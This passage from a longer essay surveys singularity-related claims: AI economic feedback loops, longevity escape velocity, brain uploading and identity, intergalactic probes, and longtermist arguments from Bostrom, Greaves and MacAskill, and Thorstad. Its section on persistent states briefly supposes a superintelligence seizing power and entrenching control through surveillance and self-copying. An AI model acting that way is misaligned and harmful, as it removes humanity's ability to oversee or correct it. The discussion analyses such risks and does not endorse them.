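The best economic case for explosive growth starts from that limit. In an ordinary economy, doubling the machines does not double output, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines could do everything workers do, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. This alone would allow rapid exponential growth. If the machines also did research, each would become more productive over time, and growth would accelerate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors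 worked out the conditions for this in 2017.

Applied to AI, the argument adds an economic loop to the research loop. Better AI earns money, the money buys more chips, and more chips produce better AI. The two loops reinforce each other, so together they could sustain acceleration even if neither could alone. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, the research loop has about 60 per cent of the required strength. In a calculation that counts only training chips, the economic loop would supply the rest if each ECI point raised the money available for those chips by about 6 per cent. At 14 points a year, that budget would more than double annually.

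AI companies' revenue has grown faster than this, but the comparison makes the loop look stronger than it is. Revenue also grows because more people hear about the products, and the companies have paid for most of their chips with investors' money. Investors could stop paying, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An industry also cannot grow faster than the economy for long. One that started at a thousandth of world output and tripled every year would equal all of it in a little over six years. Well before then, either the economy would have to grow much faster or spending on chips would have to grow more slowly. The loop can therefore start while national statistics hardly change, but they would have to change if it continued for many years.

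## The futures it is said to bring: longer lives, digital minds and expansion into space

If AI research and the AI economy both took off, the world would have far more intelligence and money. Advocates of the singularity hypothesis also expect people to stop dying of old age, minds to run on computers, and civilisation to spread through space. These are separate claims, and each depends on something that fast progress in AI does not guarantee.

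### Six epochs

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, fits all of these futures into a history of information with six epochs:

- Physics and chemistry, in which atoms and molecules hold information.
- Biology, in which DNA holds it.
- Brains, which hold it in patterns of neurons.
- Technology, in which people put it into the designs of hardware and software.
- The merger of technology with human intelligence.
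- The epoch in which "the universe wakes up", as intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computing.

Each epoch uses the results of the one before. DNA built brains, for example, and brains built technology. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch and spreads to the rest of the universe in the sixth. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of our civilisation's intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as human intelligence by the end of this century.

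The first four epochs summarise the past and the last two are forecasts. The first four do not show that one epoch has to lead to another, although listing all six together makes the forecasts look like a continuation of the same pattern. Life existed for billions of years before any animal had a brain. Animals then had brains for more than 500 million years before one species built a computer, and the other species with brains show no sign of doing so.

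Kurzweil's hopes for the fifth epoch make him a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. Transhumanism is a view about what would be good, whereas the singularity hypothesis is a prediction, so a person can accept either without the other. A transhumanist may expect progress to take centuries, and someone who expects a singularity may dread it.

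### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) compared an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff with a jet engine. The engine only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to carry the jumper upwards.

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years. Each passing year reduces that number by one, but advances in medicine add part of a year back.

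| Years added per year | Net change per year | Years left after 20 years | Years until none are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 24 | 50 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 38 | 400 |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | 42 | never |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After 20 years, a gain of 1.1 leaves the woman with only four more years of remaining life than a gain of 0.9, and even at the lower gain she would still have centuries ahead of her if it continued. How long the gain lasts matters more than whether it ever exceeds one. If medicine added 1.1 years per year for a decade and the gain then fell back to 0.2, she would live about 61 more years instead of 50, which would be a wonderful result but far from the end of ageing.

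The table subtracts a full year of remaining life expectancy for each year lived, which slightly underestimates how long people can expect to live. Anyone who survives a year has avoided that year's risks, so their remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year even if medicine does not improve.

De Grey avoids this problem by stating the requirement in terms of death rates. In the age range where most people die, the risk of dying within a year is about 10 per cent higher at each age than at the age before. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, a person's risk would therefore stay roughly level as she got older. If her risk at 60 were 1 per cent, her risk at 90 would be about 17 per cent without medical progress, 9.5 per cent if death rates fell by 2 per cent a year, and about 0.7 per cent if they fell by 10 per cent a year. She could still die in an accident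 or from an infection. Even if the risk stayed at 1 per cent forever, half of 60-year-olds would die within 69 years.

De Grey thinks this is possible because medicine could repair the damage of ageing instead of slowing it down. He lists seven kinds of damage to cells and molecules, with a proposed therapy for each. The first therapies need not be very good, because if they gave middle-aged people another 20 years, those people would still be alive when better therapies arrived. He concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

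This depends on the second round of therapies arriving on time and repairing whatever the first round left unrepaired. De Grey's test of progress was to treble the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice by starting treatment when they were two-thirds of the way through their lives. He thought this was highly probable within ten years if funders provided perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody produced such mice in that time. He was more cautious about human therapies, writing that they would probably take at least 25 years and could take 100.

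Kurzweil is less cautious. In his 2024 book, he says that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030, and in interviews this year he has said 2032 (Hopewell, 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*). He expects breakthroughs to come much more often because AI will design drugs and test them in simulated bodies within hours. De Grey now sees about an even chance of reaching escape velocity by the middle or late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

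### What death rates show

Medicine now adds about 11 weeks a year to life expectancy in the countries where people live longest, and often less. UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* describes a 2024 study led by S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of only six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, or about 0.22 years a year. According to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible in this century* (2024), the pace has fallen below 0.2 years a year in several countries, including the United States. Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century.

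Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, it rose by an average of 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast a gain of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, depending on the method. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in survival among children under five, and this part has already happened. Saving a baby adds about 80 years to one life, whereas curing a 90-year-old of one disease adds a few, and rich countries already save nearly all the babies they can. The slowdown remained even when the researchers assumed that future death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast.

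Other demographers are more hopeful. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe and found that average yearly gains for men fell from about 100 days in the 1990s to 55 in 2018–19. But gains held up much better in the best regions. The highest regional life expectancy for men rose by 64 days a year in the 1990s and 96 in the 2010s, and for women by 56 and 48. The general slowdown was strongly associated with deaths at ages 55 to 74. A biological limit near 100 can hardly explain those deaths, so this is good evidence that most of Europe could do better.

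The 96-day figure is not evidence for escape velocity, because it is only about a quarter of a year, and Kurzweil needs life expectancy to rise by at least a year every year. James Vaupel, one of the best-known optimists among demographers, thought life expectancy would keep rising by about 2.5 years per decade. *In Methuselah's Mould* quotes him as saying that it could therefore be "100 in six decades, but not 500". Demographers disagree about whether the annual gains will stay near a quarter of a year or fall well below it.

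All of these trends come from a period when doctors treated diseases and left ageing alone. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) notes that average life expectancy rose in the countries that Olshansky studied while the maximum lifespan did not change. This would be expected if medicine helped more people reach old age but did not slow ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies to Olshansky that an industry targeting the causes of ageing should do much better than one treating the symptoms, but admits that none of the new therapies is yet in wide use.

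The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Olshansky's forecast in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* holds only if ageing itself stays the same, and he has called the barrier "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". Past trends can't show that treatments for ageing will fail, because hardly anybody has received one. But they don't support a date in the early 2030s, which would require the yearly gain to grow about fivefold by then.

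The case for 2032 therefore depends almost entirely on AI. AI can probably find candidate drugs much faster than chemists could alone. Simulating a body is harder, because the simulation is useful only if it predicts what happens in real bodies, and nobody can directly test whether a treatment adds 20 years to life without waiting a long time. Researchers could use blood tests or other early signs of ageing, but they would first have to show that improving those signs delays death. Kurzweil's forecast is also hard to check because it covers only diligent and informed people, and a small group could live much longer without affecting national statistics.

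### Brain implants and brain maps

Kurzweil also sees a way past old age that does not depend on the body lasting. He expects people to merge with machines until most of their thinking happens outside the biological brain. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, describes doing this with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. They could also replace the signals from a person's senses with those of a virtual world.

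Existing brain–computer interfaces are much more modest. Neuralink, a company founded by Elon Musk and others, put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The device has about a thousand electrodes, very few for a brain with about 86 billion neurons, and lets people with paralysis move a cursor by intending to move. In January 2026 the company said that 21 people had joined its trials, up from 12 the previous September. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into a synthetic voice almost at once. These devices restore abilities that people have lost, which is much easier than improving a healthy mind.

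Kurzweil sometimes makes the technology sound more advanced than it is. He writes in the same collection that the implant for Parkinson's disease replaces the neurons that the disease destroys. The usual implant relieves symptoms by sending electrical pulses into deep parts of the brain, but it does not replace the lost neurons.

Whole-brain emulation would copy a mind onto a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections, work out how each part behaves, and run a model of the whole brain. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and act as the original person did. People usually call this "mind uploading" when the aim is to move a person into the computer.

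Brain scanning has made progress. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. The scans also require dead tissue cut into extremely thin slices, so this method could not copy a person and leave the original body alive.

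An emulation needs more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can reproduce all of the worm's behaviour on a computer, partly because the diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. Simple simulations can still be informative. One based on the fly's wiring correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and start the fly feeding.

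In 2005, Kurzweil expected scientists to understand every region of the human brain in detail within two decades, but they still don't. He also expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI companies have come much closer to achieving this, though mostly without copying the brain, so digital minds may arrive long before anybody can upload a human mind. AI could speed up brain emulation too, since software already does most of the tracing of neurons through slices of brain tissue, but it can't replace the missing measurements.

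### Whether the person survives

A merger would gradually turn into something like an upload. Kurzweil expects the machine part of a person's mind to at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same. If the two start out equal, the biological part supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years. Losing it would then barely affect what the person could do, but might mean that the person had died.

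Kurzweil tests this on himself in his essay on personal identity. He imagines that somebody scans him in his sleep and builds a perfect copy with all his memories. In the morning they tell him that the copy is running well and that they "won't be needing your old body and brain anymore". He says he would object. The copy would remember having been him, but he would still be there, and might not even know the copy existed. So the copy is somebody else, and destroying the original would be the end of him even if nobody else noticed.

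Suppose surgeons replace one of Kurzweil's neurons with a device that does the same job, then another, until no neurons remain. There are never two people, and he never notices a change. Most people find this much less frightening. But Kurzweil points out that the result is the same as if someone had copied him and destroyed the original. He argues that if that would be the end of him, gradual replacement would be too. He also believes that the body replaces nearly all of its material within weeks, in which case, by the same argument, he has already died many times. He calls this a dilemma and leaves it unresolved.

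The biology is less alarming than he suggests, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and keep most of their original DNA. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that two processes with the same result must be equivalent. Many philosophers think that a person's survival depends on her history as well as her final state. In gradual replacement, each stage of the mind directly produces the next, and no rival ever exists who could claim to be the same person.

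Whether gradual replacement or copying preserves a person depends on what a person is. If a person is a particular living brain, neither procedure preserves her, although in gradual replacement there may be no definite moment at which she dies. If a person is a continuing stream of memory and character, she survives gradual replacement, but copying is harder to settle. The original and the copy both continue the same stream, yet they are two people, so they can't both be the person who existed before the copying. Philosophers usually deal with this by saying that a copy is the original person only if nobody else continues the same stream. Whether the copy is the original person could then depend on whether someone in another room has died, which is hard to believe.

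Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* drew the more radical conclusion that we should care about whether our memories, plans and character continue, and much less about whether the result is strictly the same person. On his view, being copied and then having the original destroyed is nearly as good as ordinary survival. Chalmers, in the 2010 paper that set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, regarded gradual uploading as the safest kind. He also noted that if replacing a brain over several years preserves a person, it is hard to say why replacing it in a few minutes wouldn't.

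Experiments would not settle the question. An uploaded person would sincerely report that the procedure had worked, but so would the copy made while Kurzweil slept, even though the original Kurzweil would still exist. Nor would such reports prove that the upload had any experiences. Kurzweil expects people to accept machines as conscious once they behave convincingly, but admits that this is a prediction about people and that nobody could scientifically verify that the machines were conscious. If emulations aren't conscious, uploading is death on every one of these views that values conscious life.

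It is therefore reasonable to regard gradual replacement of the brain as survival. A person who is copied while still alive has almost no reason to regard the copy as their own survival. The method engineers are closest to achieving is slicing a dead brain and modelling it, which is much more like copying than gradual replacement.

### Probes to other galaxies

Digital minds would make long-distance space travel easier, because data weighs much less than a crew. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that about a gram of diamond, used as efficiently as physics seems to allow, could store the brain connections of the whole population of Britain. They set out to find how hard it would be to reach other galaxies, on the assumption that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Their plan works as follows:

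1. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of panels, and each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. If it takes five years to process the material and put it in place, Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four.
2. The collectors power electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at every galaxy in reach.
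3. Each probe coasts until it nears its target and then slows down with a rocket.
4. Its payload, a "replicator" of 30 grams, lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and more collectors, and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

The time in the table is how long the launchers would need all the collectors' power. The collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable energy, and the launchers waste half of that.

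| Rocket used to slow down | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

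Thirty grams seems very little for a machine that has to build an industrial civilisation, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns. The replicator, however, would start on bare rock, without the soil, water and air that an acorn has. The 500-tonne version comes from a much more conservative 1980 design, and even its launch times are short compared with a journey of millions or billions of years.

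The speed of light limits how much of the universe a civilisation can reach, and no amount of intelligence is known to remove that limit. Distant galaxies are moving away as space expands, so a probe launched now would never reach most of them. Of the roughly 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, probes at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 2.4 per cent, and probes at half light speed about 0.07 per cent. Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which our intelligence fills the whole universe, is therefore impossible unless something can travel faster than light. Kurzweil mentions hints that this might be possible but calls the idea highly speculative.

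Distance also rules out a single civilisation in any ordinary sense. A message to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about 2.5 million years to arrive, and a reply would take as long again, so the people who launched a mission there could decide what kind of society to send but could never govern it.

### Doubts about feasibility

Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must be launched for one to reach each of the most distant galaxies, and allow for 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

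Rocket efficiency matters in the same way. The fission probe must start with about a million times its final mass to be able to stop. Halving its exhaust speed would square this ratio, raising the probe's starting mass from about 30 tonnes to about 30 million tonnes. The plan leaves out better methods that might exist, such as braking against a galaxy's magnetic field. But the six-hour estimate depends on two numbers that nobody has tested.

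The lack of visible aliens is another reason for doubt. If a young civilisation can do all this with few resources, then so could many older ones. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. None have arrived, as far as anyone can tell. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, or civilisations destroy themselves first. But the engineering may also not work, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from the absence of aliens alone.

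Sending living people would be much harder than sending probes. Nobody has stayed in space for more than about 14 months at a time, and nobody knows whether children could grow up healthily on Mars, where gravity is little more than a third of Earth's. The plan avoids these problems by sending only machines, so it would count as humanity's expansion only if the machines carried human minds, rebuilt human bodies, or were successors we were happy to have.

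### Deudney's case against expansion

Advocates of space settlement often say that it would protect humanity, because a disaster on one planet would spare people on the others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settling the solar system would make a catastrophe more likely.

Much of Deudney's case concerns weapons. Spaceflight involves moving heavy objects very fast, which is also how bombardment works, and the best-developed use of rockets is to carry nuclear warheads through space. A settlement able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Large asteroids hit Earth so rarely that the ability to steer them might add more danger than it removed. Deudney also expects settlements to become independent, develop different interests and perhaps different bodies, and arm themselves against one another with no government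 above them. People in a sealed habitat depend on whoever controls the air, which would favour tyranny. Nobody on Earth could easily check what a distant settlement was doing with dangerous technology.

The galaxy-scale plan supports the point about weapons, because a one-kilogram object at 99 per cent of light speed carries the energy of about 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Armstrong and Sandberg also expect that a dominant group might fill the universe with "police probes" just to stop others from getting there first, which is the kind of rivalry that worries Deudney.

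Deudney's argument is strongest for the next few centuries, when everyone would still live within range of everyone else. It is weaker for settlements in other galaxies, which would take millions of years to attack one another and would be very hard to destroy all at once. If humanity survives the dangerous early stage, expansion might make it safer. Deudney gives reasons to expect more danger but cannot say how much, and the benefit of a second home is just as uncertain. A colony on Mars would help humanity survive a pandemic, but probably not a hostile machine intelligence, which could go there too.

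Deudney recommends putting off large-scale settlement and using space mainly to protect and study the Earth. A singularity would make that advice harder to follow, because it could bring the technology for settlement within decades and leave very little time to agree on rules.

### Which futures need a singularity

Of these three futures, the singularity hypothesis itself implies only digital minds, in the limited sense that machines far more intelligent than humans would reason and plan. It does not imply that these machines would be conscious or that a human could become one.

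A singularity would make long lives, whole-brain emulation and expansion into space more likely, provided that whoever or whatever controlled the machines wanted these outcomes. They need not arrive together. A machine intelligence that killed everyone could still send probes to billions of galaxies. A singularity could also leave people safe and rich on Earth, with no wish to expand into space.

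Most of these futures could happen without a singularity. De Grey's plan for repairing the body did not rely on AI. Brain implants will probably improve whether or not machines learn to design their successors. Armstrong and Sandberg allow "the next few millennia" for developing AI and self-replicating machines, and remark that even a million years would be short by cosmic standards. Ordinary progress might be enough if it continued for that long and hit no hard limit.

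Of these predictions, Kurzweil's dates depend most on the singularity. Somebody who is 60 today has little chance of escaping old age if medicine continues at its present pace, but expansion into space can wait, because the nearby galaxies will still be there in 10,000 years. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore removes much of what it promises to people now alive, but hardly affects the possibility of an enormous future for their descendants.

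## The argument for putting the far future first

The possibility of an enormous future affects today's priorities only if people alive now can change how it turns out. People who put the far future first think they can. Their argument has three premises:

- The future could contain vastly more lives than the present.
- Those lives count as much as ours do.
- We can predictably affect whether those lives happen or how good they are.

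In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley stress that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. They conclude that in some of our most important choices, the effects on the far future outweigh any nearer benefit.

The argument depends on counting well-being equally whenever it occurs. If well-being counted for 1 per cent less with each year that passes, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today. Even if the population stayed constant forever, well-being after the first hundred years would make up only about 37 per cent of the discounted total. Few moral philosophers accept such a discount, because a date alone doesn't seem to make suffering matter less. Economists are more divided. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites a survey in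 which 38 per cent of academic economists who work on discounting favoured a rate of zero or close to it.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and estimated that it has 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. It could hold far more if the people were simulated on computers. Bostrom assumed that a star could power 10^42 calculations per second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38.

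If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay prevents more than 10^13 biological lives, or about 10^29 simulated ones. Both estimates depend on people being able to settle other galaxies, and the larger one also depends on simulated minds being conscious. But the argument requires only that the number be huge, which it would still be if it were a million times smaller.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than about developing technology quickly, even though delay loses value. Suppose a civilisation, once it has spread, lasts a billion years and each year is equally good. Raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years, which loses 1 per cent of the value. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that a gain of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million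 years. People today can speed technology up by decades at most. A utilitarian should therefore prefer safety whenever an act has even a slight effect on it, and Bostrom shortens the utilitarian rule to "Minimize existential risk!"

The calculation assumes that a civilisation that survives its present dangers will then last for a very long time. It also assumes the impersonal view. Bostrom reaches a different answer for a utilitarian who cares only about particular people. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a terrible loss, but in his view roughly comparable with the losses from poverty, hunger and disease.

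The possibility of a singularity changes this result. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing within present lifetimes. If either happened, some people now alive might have billions of years of subjective experience. They would have a great deal to lose from extinction, but also from delay, because they could die of old age while waiting. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety, a trade-off Bostrom returned to in 2026.

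### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with the best ways of helping people now, rather than comparing safety with speed as Bostrom did. They define strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as which career to choose or how to spend money that isn't tied to any cause. The claim is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a hundred years from now.

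The best-known statement of the view, in the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, is stronger in tone. It says that in evaluating actions we can often "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years", at least to begin with, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". The 2021 version drops both phrases and applies the claim to the most important decisions instead of "a wide class" of them. It also says that near-term benefits need not be small in absolute terms. But it maintains that one can identify the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects alone, so critics who quote the old sentence are still addressing a position the paper holds. A forum post, *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, argues that the new definition serves much the same purpose more precisely.

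Greaves and MacAskill use mosquito nets as their near-future benchmark, since these save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they need to estimate the expected number of future people. A 50 per cent chance that there will be none only halves this number, while a small chance of an enormous future can multiply it many times over. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider conservative, and they also try two much lower ones. The lowest, 10^14, corresponds to ten billion people per century for a million years, all on Earth and none of them digital.

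| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^24 are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI figures are based on the assumptions that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that a well-spent billion dollars would prevent it in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The billion then improves humanity's chances of avoiding such a catastrophe by one in 100,000, and each $100 improves them by one in a trillion. Multiplying the improvement per $100 by the number of future lives gives the last row.

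Without space settlement or digital minds, only spending on AI safety is more cost-effective than bed nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for how cost-effective it is. The estimates for asteroid spending are much better grounded, but it outperforms bed nets only if the future is enormous. So the case depends either on a future as large as a singularity is supposed to bring, or on a guess about how much safer money can make AI.

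Greaves and MacAskill add that people could pay for research into better ways of helping the far future, or save the money until a good opportunity arises. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 to Boston, and by 1990 the fund had grown to almost $5 million. Saving makes sense if good opportunities will keep arising for centuries, but the money may come too late if a singularity settles the main questions within decades.

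Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to choose what is best for the far future even if utilitarianism is false. Most moral theories allow very large benefits to override minor personal preferences, provided that nobody's rights are violated. But even if this argument succeeds, it applies only to the next dollar spent, not to all spending. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney therefore distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from more expansive versions.

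### What a singularity adds

A singularity would add to the argument most obviously by increasing the number of lives the future could hold. In the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, the Earth could support 10^10 biological or 10^14 digital lives per century, and the Milky Way could support 10^25 biological or 10^34 digital lives per century. Digital minds would therefore multiply the number of future lives by ten thousand if humanity stayed on Earth and by a billion if it settled the galaxy. Humanity might create digital minds without a singularity, but a singularity would make this more likely and bring it about sooner.

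A singularity could also give people today unusual influence over the far future. Most attempts to influence distant centuries fail because later events wipe out their effects. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that tend to last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another would be a world controlled by a superintelligence that had seized power itself, or that a dictator had used to take over and then made his successor. Its control could last because it could watch everyone and copy itself instead of growing old. If the world is about to settle into one of several such states, a small action now could make a difference for as long as civilisation lasts.

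In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that there would be many such choices. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, with 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide on his reply. People and institutions would not speed up as much, so they would have far less time to think about hard-to-reverse decisions.

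The decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "forks in the road of human progress" concern new weapons, dictatorships built on AI, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital beings. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some of the decisions would come before anyone had an aligned superintelligence to consult. Others, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them before the intelligence explosion.

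Their thought experiment shows why haste would be dangerous, but not that the results would be permanent. Many decisions in the twentieth century looked irreversible, yet many of the empires and ideologies of 1925 had gone by 2025. Rulers die, their successors change course, and their states lose wars. A permanent outcome would require something without these weaknesses, which a ruling superintelligence might be. Rapid change also makes it harder to know which actions would help, so people may gain more influence over the future without becoming better at predicting the effects of using it.

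Finally, a singularity might end the danger of extinction. Whether the argument succeeds depends heavily on this possibility, and explaining why takes a little algebra.

### Thorstad's challenge

People who want to prevent extinction often point out how likely it is. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such pessimism weakens the case for putting extinction first, even for someone who accepts utilitarianism and expected value.

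Let v be the value of a century of human life, and let r be the risk that humanity dies out in any given century. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, the present one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, because humanity will probably not last long. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

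Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value, v, and the chance of a further future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

A higher r leaves more danger to remove but less of the future to save, and these effects offset each other exactly. Halving the risk gains 0.5v whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing all danger for a century gains only v, the value of one more century like this one.

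The result is worse for pessimists if we measure reductions in risk in percentage points instead of as fractions of the risk. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.005v if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v if it is 0.2 per cent. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of v if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

The result changes completely if later centuries are safe. This is the time of perils hypothesis: existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is r this century and s in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, so the gain is

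fr × v/s.

With r at 20 per cent and s at 0.01 per cent, halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 10,000v. The gain is 1,000v, which is 2,000 times the gain when the risk stays constant.

The safe period must also start soon. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of halving this century's risk when the risk is otherwise 20 per cent per century until the perilous period ends.

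| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 2v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 2v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

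The same algebra shows how optimistic Greaves and MacAskill's estimates are. If ten billion people live in each century, their lowest estimate of 10^14 future lives requires humanity to last an average of 10,000 more centuries, which implies a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a century. At a constant 20 per cent, humanity can expect only about 40 billion more lives. If a billion dollars still improved the odds by one in 100,000, $100 of AI spending would then save about 0.05 lives, only twice as many as $100 spent on nets. Long-term spending might still be a good use of money, but its advantage would no longer be astronomical.

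### A sudden increase in size

Thorstad's challenge is weaker if later centuries are worth much more than this one. In his examples, with the risk constant at 20 per cent, halving it for this century gains 2.5v if the value of a century grows linearly, 22.5v if it grows with the square of time, and about 300v if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, and notes that it would have to begin soon to matter much.

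Those models all describe gradual growth, but a singularity might bring a sudden jump. Suppose that from the next century onward, each century is worth G times as much as this one. At a constant risk, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

frv + f(1 − r)Gv.

If digital minds multiplied the Earth's population by 10,000, halving this century's 20 per cent risk would gain about 4,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every later century. So the time of perils, though the usual answer to Thorstad, is not the only one. The argument from a larger population also depends on a singularity, and it works only if digital lives are conscious and count as much as ours.

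### Whether a superintelligence would end the danger

Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. He examines three reasons to expect safety despite this.

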